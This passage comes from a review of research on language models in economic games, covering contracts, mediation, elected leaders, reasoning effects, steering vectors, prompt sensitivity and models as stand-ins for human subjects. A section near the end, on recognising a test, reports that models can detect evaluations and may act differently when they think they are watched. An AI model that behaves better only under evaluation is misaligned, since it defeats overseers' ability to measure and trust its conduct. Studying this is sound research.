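Without the contract, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but with the contract it earns 1 point less. Any payment above 1 point would reverse the incentive.

The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

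| Rule | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma (two players) | Public goods (three players) | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 32% | 41% | 17% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 36% | 10% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

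Contracts and mediation worked best, especially among the more capable models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, which lowered the average for mediation. Cooperation fell from 59% under repetition to 32% or less under reputation, where partners changed. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

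The prisoner's dilemma and public goods columns also show the effect of group size. In both games, the other players gain twice what a cooperator gives up, and grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. Yet repeating the game achieved 77% of the possible gain with two players and only 33% with three. A group of three is more likely to include a model that defects, and the others can't punish it without hurting each other. Contracts avoid this problem because only the defector has to pay.

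These results show how well each model understands a rule, but they show little about its generosity, since the same models defected without the rules and cooperated under them. The experiments also had automatic enforcement, whereas a contract between real companies' agents would need someone to verify what each side did and collect the payment.

An enforced contract can also be a bad deal for one side. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets under full cooperation. Both models' scores varied widely between repetitions.

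### Leaders and laws

Other studies have added political institutions to GovSim's fishery. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elected a leader who proposed a fishing policy. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55% and its survival time by 129%. The researchers assigned the candidates' characters, from altruistic to competitive, and voters most often chose candidates who had been told to favour the group. The gains may therefore come from those instructions as well as from the elections.

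Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write binding laws as computer code and vote on them. An agent starved and dropped out if it couldn't obtain 7 units of fish per round from its catch or savings. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without lawmaking and 75% of runs with it, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the figures were 0% and 2.5%, respectively.

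Under scarcity, agents often proposed laws expelling a member to save the rest, but they usually voted them down, partly out of self-interest. Qwen 3.5 122B approved expulsion laws it had proposed 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3% when it named Qwen. The wording of the ballot also affected the vote. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round.

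Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start worked better than lawmaking alone and raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful runs. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the treasury, but those laws didn't require anyone to vote for their own removal.

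## Where cooperative tendencies come from

Rules can make selfish players cooperate, but they don't explain why models behave differently under the same rules. Two finished models usually differ in their training text, later training and size all at once, so comparing them is weak evidence about causes. Experiments that change one thing about a single model give better evidence.

### Training text

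Models learn from writing that praises cooperation, but also from textbooks that explain why rational players defect. Affonso suggests that this shared material is why models from different companies play competitive games so similarly. The idea is plausible, but the study didn't vary any model's training text.

Single words can also trigger learned behaviour. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with options called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When asked to choose without reasoning, Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round. The smaller Llama-3-8B almost always defected, and cooperation collapsed when the larger models played against it.

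The larger models still cooperated with one another when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but not when neutral labels replaced the two words. In 48 further games with random payoffs and neutral wording, no model settled on full cooperation in any of the dilemmas. The models were not skilled selfish players in these games either, since Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of them and Llama-3-70B in none.

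The words therefore caused much of this cooperation. The association between "cooperate" and good behaviour probably comes from training text, and later training could have strengthened it, but the experiment changed only the prompt, so it did not test either explanation.

Kumar and colleagues changed Qwen3-32B's training text with invented documents, which shifted how much the model trusted people. This result doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's trust comes from its original training text.

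### Post-training

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o to follow different utility functions. They used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player is equally likely to move first or second.

The self-interested version should maximise E(x, y), its expected payoff when it plays strategy x and expects the other player to play y. The moral version should maximise

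U = (1 − κ) · E(x, y) + κ · E(x, x)

E(x, x) is what the player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. This term reflects Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The weight κ was 0.5. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this formula has no term for the other player's payoff.

In one of the training games, mutual cooperation pays 81 each and mutual defection 38 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 34. Both versions assume that others cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after the first mover cooperates and 11% after the first mover defects. The expected payoff from cooperating first is then 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or about 47, compared with about 44 from defecting first, so even the self-interested player cooperates when it moves first. When it moves second, it defects even if the first mover cooperated,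 because defecting then pays 90 and cooperating pays 81.

For the moral player, the same betrayal adds about 1.5 points to E(x, y). But because each player would now betray the other, it lowers E(x, x) from 81 to 62, the average of 34 and 90. With equal weights on the two terms, the moral player therefore returns cooperation.

Lu and colleagues gave each version 400 such games with different payoffs, along with a written calculation and the best strategy for each game. In most of the games, the best strategy under the intended preferences differed from the best one under altruism or inequality aversion. The table shows how often each player cooperated in six test games.

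| Player | Moving first | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The moral version's averages are similar to GPT-4o's, but its choices depended more on the payoffs. GPT-4o returned cooperation at least 90% of the time in every game. The moral version did so every time in five games but only 32% of the time in the sixth, where mutual cooperation paid 45 each and betrayal paid 90 to the betrayer and 10 to the other player. In that game, two players who both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second average 50 each across the two roles, so under the formula, betrayal is the better choice.

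The self-interested version fits its formula less well. It always cooperated when moving first, even when its stated expectations made defection more profitable. In one game, cooperation was worth about 36 points under those expectations, and defection about 56. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many games in which opening with cooperation was the best choice.

This experiment shows that a little post-training can reverse a model's response to cooperation, but not that OpenAI's own post-training made GPT-4o so cooperative. Testing that would require running the same games on the model before and after OpenAI's training.

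Affonso's claim that the developer predicts cooperation is weaker evidence about post-training, because developers also differ in their data and model sizes. Affonso suggests Anthropic's training method as a possible cause, but acknowledges that the data can't identify one. Anthropic's models explain their choices in similar language, and Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. But similar language doesn't guarantee similar choices, since Claude Haiku 4.5 shares this language and cooperated far less than Anthropic's larger models.

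### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game. Four players each had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among the four, so a contribution of 100 points returned only 50 to the player who made it.

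GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 reasoning steps. Most of the drop occurred within the first five or six steps. In another test, asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by about 58%. Both tests changed only the procedure, not the model, although a request to reconsider may also imply that the first answer was wrong.

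Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models in six games, with 100 trials for each. The table shows the three games that measure cooperation.

| Models, without → with reasoning | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation rate | Public goods: cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
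| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it switches reasoning on within one model. It also shows by far the smallest drop in cooperation in the two dilemmas where the other models had high cooperation rates without reasoning. OpenAI's o1 differs from GPT-4o in training as well as reasoning, so its lower cooperation can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

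The other three games measured willingness to punish unfair or uncooperative players, with mixed results. When a player took points from someone else, o1 spent points to punish that player in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 punished in all 100 trials, slightly more often than V3.

Groups earned less when their members played selfishly. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but each additional o1 player reduced the group's earnings.

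Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Each round, the copies chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. In the first group, a player could spend one token to give another member one token or take away three.

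| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People contributed 18.3 in the experiment that this design copies. They also punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

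All the reasoning models contributed less than the other models, but o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased. If reasoning itself caused selfishness, it should have contributed less. This suggests that something else about these models also mattered, though the evidence is limited because the high-effort setting and o1-preview had only one run each.

### Later models that reason and cooperate

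The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested do reason, and they nearly always cooperated with generous partners. In one game, Gemini 3 wrote that with 19 rounds left, it was worth risking a low payoff now for steady cooperation later. This calculation is sound, so careful reasoning can lead to defection in a single-round game and cooperation in a long one.

That explains much of the contrast with Li and Shirado's one-round games. It may also help explain Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results. Their game was repeated, but it had seven players whose identities changed every round, so a player couldn't build a relationship with a particular partner.

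The earlier results also depended on a very high rate of cooperation without reasoning. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma described cooperation as "Give 100 points to your partner", and GPT-4o chose it 95% of the time. In Pal and colleagues' one-round game, which labelled the choices with letters, GPT-4o never cooperated even without reasoning, so reasoning could not have reduced its cooperation.

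Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that cooperation was similarly fragile. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step, its cooperation rate fell from 100% to almost zero, even though the options were still called "Cooperate" and "Defect". The Qwen models' average rates fell to at most 22% and 15%. *The Memory Curse* (2026) likewise found that two Llama models with reasoning switched off cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma, however much history they were given. In these cases, reasoning seems to replace an automatic response with a calculation.

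Extended thinking may have little effect on cooperation when a model can already write out its reasons before choosing. In Affonso's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. Both models could write out reasons even without extended thinking, so this comparison doesn't test reasoning against no reasoning.

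Training has also changed between generations. When de Melo and colleagues gave the newer models less room to think, the models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, where cooperating is always the best choice. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from thinking longer about each decision. Nobody in these studies ran o1 or o3-mini alongside the newest models in the same game, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from better training and how much from longer games and friendlier partners.

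### Finding generosity inside a model

A model processes text in layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to search Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for features linked to giving.

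They ran two dictator-game prompts that differed by one word, describing the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave 49.1% when described as generous, 22.1% when described as selfish, and 46.4% with neither word. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other and measured how strongly each feature pointed in the direction of the difference. They kept features that pointed the same way across nine versions of the prompts and selected the 2,048 strongest.

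To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers copied feature values from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. The most influential group was 328 features that are relatively more active on problems requiring several steps of reasoning. Setting these features to their values from the selfish prompt during a run with the generous prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the difference in giving between the two prompts. Doing the same with 328 features drawn at random from the unclassified ones changed giving by only 0.6 percentage points.

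The team then combined the differences into one steering vector f and added it to the activations h while the model read a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + s · f

Positive values of the strength s moved the model towards an even split, and negative values moved it towards giving nothing.

These interventions show that changing the features is enough to change the model's choice, but not that the same features produce its normal 46.4%. The researchers found these features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so the vector may work partly like a hidden instruction. Negative steering pushes the model towards selfishness, but it doesn't test whether ordinary giving disappears when the features are removed.

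Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found another such control in Llama-3-8B. They converted the model's activations into word probabilities after each layer and found that it leaned towards "Defect" for the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% before the last layer cut it to 39%. Changing the strength of one direction at one layer could move the choice from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. But this pattern, too, depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so being able to control the choice doesn't establish that the model has a general preference for cooperation.

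### Changing a tendency on purpose

Instructions are the easiest way to change a model's behaviour, but their effects depend on the wording and the game. GPT-4o remained highly cooperative whether Lu and colleagues told it to be self-interested or moral. In Pal and colleagues' game, however, adding one sentence made it always defect.

Fine-tuning had a stronger effect in the game Lu and colleagues trained on, but it carried over unevenly to their trust game. In that game, a banker who has received money either returns a share or keeps everything. The banker's payoffs have the same structure as the second mover's in the prisoner's dilemma after the first mover cooperates, so the self-interested version should always have kept the money. It returned a share 55% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-4o before training. It returned money more often when keeping it paid 90 (77%) than when keeping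 it paid 80 (33%).

In the ultimatum game, training moved both versions away from the behaviour their formulas predict. Refusing an offer left each player with 10 points and the lowest offer in the test was 15, so a self-interested responder should have accepted every offer. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the time, but the self-interested version accepted only 56%. Lu and colleagues expect a Kantian player to propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but their moral version always proposed an even split and accepted 49% of the time.

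The models also acted as two competing sellers. When the prompt encouraged high prices, GPT-4o charged close to what a monopolist would, and the moral version charged the least of the three models. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested version priced at the Nash equilibrium and the moral version priced below it. The moral formula instead favours prices above the equilibrium, because two sellers who both charge more earn more, which raises E(x, x). Training clearly affected behaviour outside the original game, but the models did not apply the formula there.

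Zhang and colleagues' steering vector carried over to other games more consistently. They built it from the dictator game alone, yet positive steering also increased contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game. In the trust game, positive steering raised the average investment from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, while negative steering lowered it to 2.8%. Steering barely changed answers to three numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing, so the vector wasn't simply pushing all numbers up.

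Positive steering also raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. If steering had only increased the model's concern for the other player's payoff, it would have lowered that minimum. The vector therefore seems to promote even splits more than concern for others, and a developer who used it to make a model more generous might also make the model more likely to reject a deal.

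## Do game results measure stable preferences?

The steering vector's effects carried over from one game to others, but adding a single sentence reversed GPT-4o's play. Findings like these support two different interpretations of models' behaviour in games.

A model's repeated choices in games may reveal a disposition that will appear elsewhere. If so, a model that splits $10 evenly will also lean towards even terms when it negotiates. But the choices may instead depend on the wording, on a role that the model picks up from the prompt, or on recall of textbook games. In that case, a cooperation rate measured with one prompt might not hold for another.

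If a model has a stable preference, its choices should stay the same when a researcher changes the labels, units, language or story but not the incentives. Preference weights estimated in one game should also predict its choices in another. Its choices should change when the payoffs change in a way that matters to a player with that preference. Without this test, a researcher couldn't tell whether a model that always answers "half" dislikes inequality or merely repeats a safe answer.

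### Labels and prompts

Bin Tareaf compared two kinds of change across twelve small open models. Some only presented the same information differently, such as writing the game history as prose instead of a table. Others altered the content or design, such as adding moral wording or a self-interested character. Presentation changes significantly shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and content or design changes did so in 56 of 111. Most reformatting had no detectable effect, although ten runs per condition could easily miss a small one. The exceptions were large. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40.

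Models differ considerably in how stable their choices are in the dictator game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on ten neutral wordings of the game, with ten runs of each. It also tested eight versions each of the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). Most models usually split the money evenly, and Claude 3 Haiku almost always did. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash became more generous under a long system prompt taken from DeepSeek's chatbot. Gemini also gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the same currency.

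Gemini's choices in this game don't reflect a stable preference over amounts. Claude's even splits might, but they could also come from a safe default answer. Both would produce the same choices here, because the design gave a player who dislikes inequality no reason to depart from half.

### Payoffs in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same factor shouldn't change the choices of a selfish player or one with Fehr–Schmidt preferences, so researchers can test an exact prediction. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five models in 10,000 ten-round games, with each model playing a copy of itself.

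Players had to minimise their penalties. Each received a penalty of 2 if both chose option B and 6 if both chose option A. If they chose differently, the player who chose A received 0 and the one who chose B received 10, so B is the cooperative option. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points higher a model's cooperation rate was when it was told it was cooperative rather than selfish.

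| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Effect of "cooperative", no penalty above 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale of the penalties. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks the most stable on average, but its average combines two large shifts in opposite directions. It cooperated more under tiny penalties when told to be selfish, and more under larger penalties when told to be cooperative. People also respond to stakes, but Han and colleagues note that these effects are usually modest and tend to go in one direction within a game.

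A player might have a dislike of betraying the other player that stays the same whatever the size of the penalties. That dislike would matter most when the penalties are tiny, so cooperation should be highest then. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were smallest, so a fixed dislike of betrayal can't explain its behaviour.

Some models may have misread the penalties as winnings, which would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma with the options reversed. Choosing B would earn more whatever the other player did (10 rather than 6 if the other chose A, and 2 rather than 0 if the other chose B), but both players would do better if both chose A than if both chose B. A selfish player would therefore choose B, which the study counts as cooperation, and a cooperative player would choose A. Qwen and Grok show this pattern at every scale, and the other three models show it when the penalties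 are tiny. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the games correctly, but not whether the models understood them. If the models did misread the penalties, these cooperation rates don't measure their preferences, which may still be stable.

The study also compared prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and the most cooperative language differed from model to model. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward, so differences involving those prompts can't be attributed to language alone.

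### Changing the story

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, set each of four games in five stories, including a diplomatic summit, a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends. They ran each combination 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2.

The setting mattered more than the payoffs for GPT-3.5, which often defected even in a harmony game, where cooperating always earns more. GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs, but it cooperated in all four games when the players were friends. The payoffs also affected LLaMA-2 more than the setting did, though by a smaller margin.

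GPT-4's treatment of friends could still reflect a stable preference, because a preference can depend on who the other player is. Many people, for example, treat friends better than business rivals. GPT-3.5's results are harder to explain by a preference over outcomes, because it largely ignored the outcomes.

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used many more stories. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 versions of the prisoner's dilemma for each combination of topic, relationship and real or imaginary world. GPT-4o sensibly cooperated more with allies (72% of the time) than with enemies (44%). Its average cooperation rate was 59% in both real and imaginary worlds, but there were large shifts within that average. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, moving to an imaginary world cut its cooperation from 98% to 37%, so cooperation must have risen in other stories.

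This drop is less clear evidence of unstable preferences than a change in choices after rescaling a payoff table would be. The stories described outcomes in words, without numbers, and each combination had its own set of stories, so some of the imaginary ones may have made cooperation look less worthwhile.

### From one game to another

A cooperative player can still ruin a shared resource if it plans badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated what a model values and how well it pursues those values at the same time. Their utility function includes the player's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes. The value of an action a in situation s is

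Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δ · V(s′)]

ΔU is the immediate change in utility, V(s′) is the best value available from the next situation, and δ is the weight on the future. If δ is 0, even a player who cares about the group ignores damage that appears in the next round. The researchers also allowed for players planning only one step ahead, repeating the last move or choosing at random.

Abels and colleagues tested language models in a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a game in which players face a collective risk. Behavioural models fitted to choices in one game helped to predict choices in the others, which supports the idea of a general disposition. But preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict choices in the games. They also gave the language models 24 different sets of priorities to follow, so some of the consistency between games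 may come from those instructions.

Preferences about risk have a similar problem. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse and rejected options that were worse in every respect. Yet the estimated preferences changed across prompts that should not have affected them. A model can therefore choose sensibly within each prompt without having the same preference across prompts.

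### Models as stand-ins for people

A model that stands in for human subjects needs to reproduce human choices, whether or not it has preferences of its own.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played 121 games. In every game, the payoff was 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The payoff for cooperating with a defector, S, ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, T, ranged from 5 to 15. Three small open models played each game 20 times.

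| Predictor | Average cooperation rate | Correlation with people across games | Typical error per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

The human cooperation rate was 48%. Llama followed the human pattern best, while Qwen was closest to the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93. (The typical errors are square roots of the average squared errors that the paper reports.)

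Llama's good fit depended heavily on prompting and filtering. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked it for only a letter, its answers looked almost random. They then asked for longer answers, prescribed the reasoning steps and used Qwen to reject answers with logical errors. They chose the prompt versions that produced the most cooperation in games where S was at least as large as T, which is also where people cooperated most. The correlation of 0.89 therefore describes Llama together with this filter, on games they had already used to design the setup.

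The team also ran Llama on 320 games that people had not played and registered its predictions in advance. There were no human results for these games, so the study shows that a model can replicate human averages but does not yet show that it can predict them in new games.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether agents tuned on a few games could predict people's choices in new ones. They explain that a prompt can fit one experiment too closely. For example, "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" might match how much people give from $20, but it makes no sense when they have only $5. They instead gave GPT-4o agents instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning and tuned the mix of agents on a few related games. They then drew 1,500 games from a set of 883,320 new ones and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the agents assigned people's actual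 choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did.

### Matching the average and matching the spread

Even a perfect match to the average can miss how individuals behave. The original Barcelona researchers sorted players into five groups, each with a simple rule. The table shows how those rules apply to two games.

| Group | Share of people | Cooperates when | S = 7, T = 12 | S = 2, T = 12 |
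|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T | no | no |
| Pessimist | 21% | S is above 5 | yes | no |
| Optimist | 20% | T is below 10 | no | no |
| Trustful | 17% | always | yes | yes |
| Undefined | 12% | at random | half the time | half the time |
| Everyone | 100% | | 44% | 23% |

Under these rules, a person who cooperated in the first game has about a 45% chance of cooperating in the second, because many of those who cooperated in the first are trustful. A model that cooperated at random 44% of the time in the first game and 23% in the second would match both averages. But its second choice would not depend on its first, so it would be no use for predicting what a particular person will do.

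A model's choices can also not vary at all. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy (2026)*, people and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could share 30 cents with a person whom the researchers described in one of two ways. The median transfer for both was 0 cents under one description and 15 cents under the other. Claude gave exactly those amounts every time, while people's transfers varied.

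Averages from a single round can also hide differences over time. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed close to the human figure in the first round, but none did by the tenth. People's contributions usually fall as the game goes on, but seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start.

Researchers can restore some of the missing variety with instructions. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a model scores from 1 to 5 for traits such as altruism and risk aversion, and searched for scores that reproduced the choices of 78,657 people in ten game roles. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match the human distributions closely. Scores fitted to a person's choices in some games also helped predict that person's choices in a game left out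 of the fitting.

Models that can imitate many kinds of people are useful to social scientists, but this flexibility makes it harder to interpret a single result as the model's own preference. Even when the prompt assigns no role, it may still suggest a particular kind of player.

### Famous games and imaginary money

Descriptions of many of these games appear in models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the rules of an experiment in which players earn points by choosing the same word. Most identified it as a coordination game and named the best move after a success, and many predicted how a group would eventually behave. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising a game with unusual symbols won't stop models from recognising it by its structure.

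A model that recognises a game isn't necessarily choosing its moves from recall. Bin Tareaf asked models to name the games and found that their ability to do so didn't predict how they played. Changing the incentives is a better test for recall. When he altered the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperation always earned more, Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is the textbook result for the ordinary game, but in this version it only loses points.

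The lack of real payment is a separate problem. In the Barcelona experiment, people earned lottery tickets, while Cera Palatsi and colleagues only told the models that each point was worth €10. A model loses nothing by giving away half of an imaginary sum, so its choice may show only which answer it treats as appropriate.

### Recognising a test

A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is in an experiment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models (2025)* describes evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify tests of its alignment and often their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* used a simple classifier to separate test prompts from ordinary ones based on the activations of six models. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

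*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but warns that such remarks give only a lower limit on models' awareness of being tested. A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it believes a game is real.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. *Value Leakage (2026)* studied a task in which a note about a donation can bias a model's answers. Telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced that bias in almost all of them. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* reviews other experiments in which adding or removing statements of this awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. None of this work used economic games, so it can't show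 whether awareness makes models more generous in them. That is still a real risk, because a prompt that offers $10 to divide with an anonymous player looks much more like an experiment than like ordinary work.

### Controls that would separate the two readings

Each control below tests whether choices come from a stable preference or from the prompt or recall. Han and colleagues propose describing outcomes only by rank, which would show whether the numbers themselves affect the choices.

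| Control | Expected with a stable preference | Expected otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Swap labels and order, and use several neutral wordings | same choices | choices follow a letter, a position or a phrase |
| Rescale the payoffs, or give only their rank | similar choices | choices follow the size of the numbers |
| Ask which outcome is best for each player | correct answers, with choices that fit them | choices that rest on a misreading |
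| Change the incentives in a famous game | choices change as the estimated weights predict | the textbook choice persists |
| Draw new games at random and register predictions | weights from earlier games predict the choices | predictions no better than a simple rule |
| Put the same decision inside an ordinary task, with and without a note that it is a test | same choices | choices differ |

Researchers also have to control for their own procedure. In another of Bin Tareaf's experiments, groups of 24 agents had to agree on a name from a list of ten. Every agent saw the list in the same order, and several models immediately agreed on the first name on it, which looked like pure recall. When each agent instead received its own shuffled list, most groups still agreed, but only after a period of mismatches.

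That agreement on a name was the only finding in 9,115 runs that held under enough changes of wording and incentives for Bin Tareaf to call it robust. All twelve models were small, and none of the studies above tested a frontier model with the full set of controls.

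## Acting and advising on behalf of people

In most of the experiments so far, a model played for itself, and its choices cost nobody any money. In practice, a model usually acts for someone, whom economists call the principal. The principal's instructions can then conflict with the model's own disposition, and the people it deals with have their own views about what a machine will do and ought to do. The role alone can change a model's choices. Several of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested made lower offers when advising a user than when playing for themselves.

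### What principals ask for

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could profit from a lie when delegating a task. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning 1 cent for each reported 1 and up to 6 cents for each reported 6. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and ten reported sixes earn 60.

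Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each of the six possible results, pick a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported, and how the participant instructed the machine | Honest participants |
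|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each result | about 75% |
| Machine, with a chosen set of examples | about 50% |
| Machine, with a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. The three methods offered different options, so the percentages are not fully comparable, but the main results also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls. Köbis and colleagues argue that a dial makes cheating easier because people can ask for profit without explicitly asking for a lie. This can't explain the whole effect, because honesty also fell when people had to write the false reports into a rule.

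Most people instruct a language model in ordinary sentences. When 390 participants did this, they said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating and roughly 15% asked for as much cheating as possible. They didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents.

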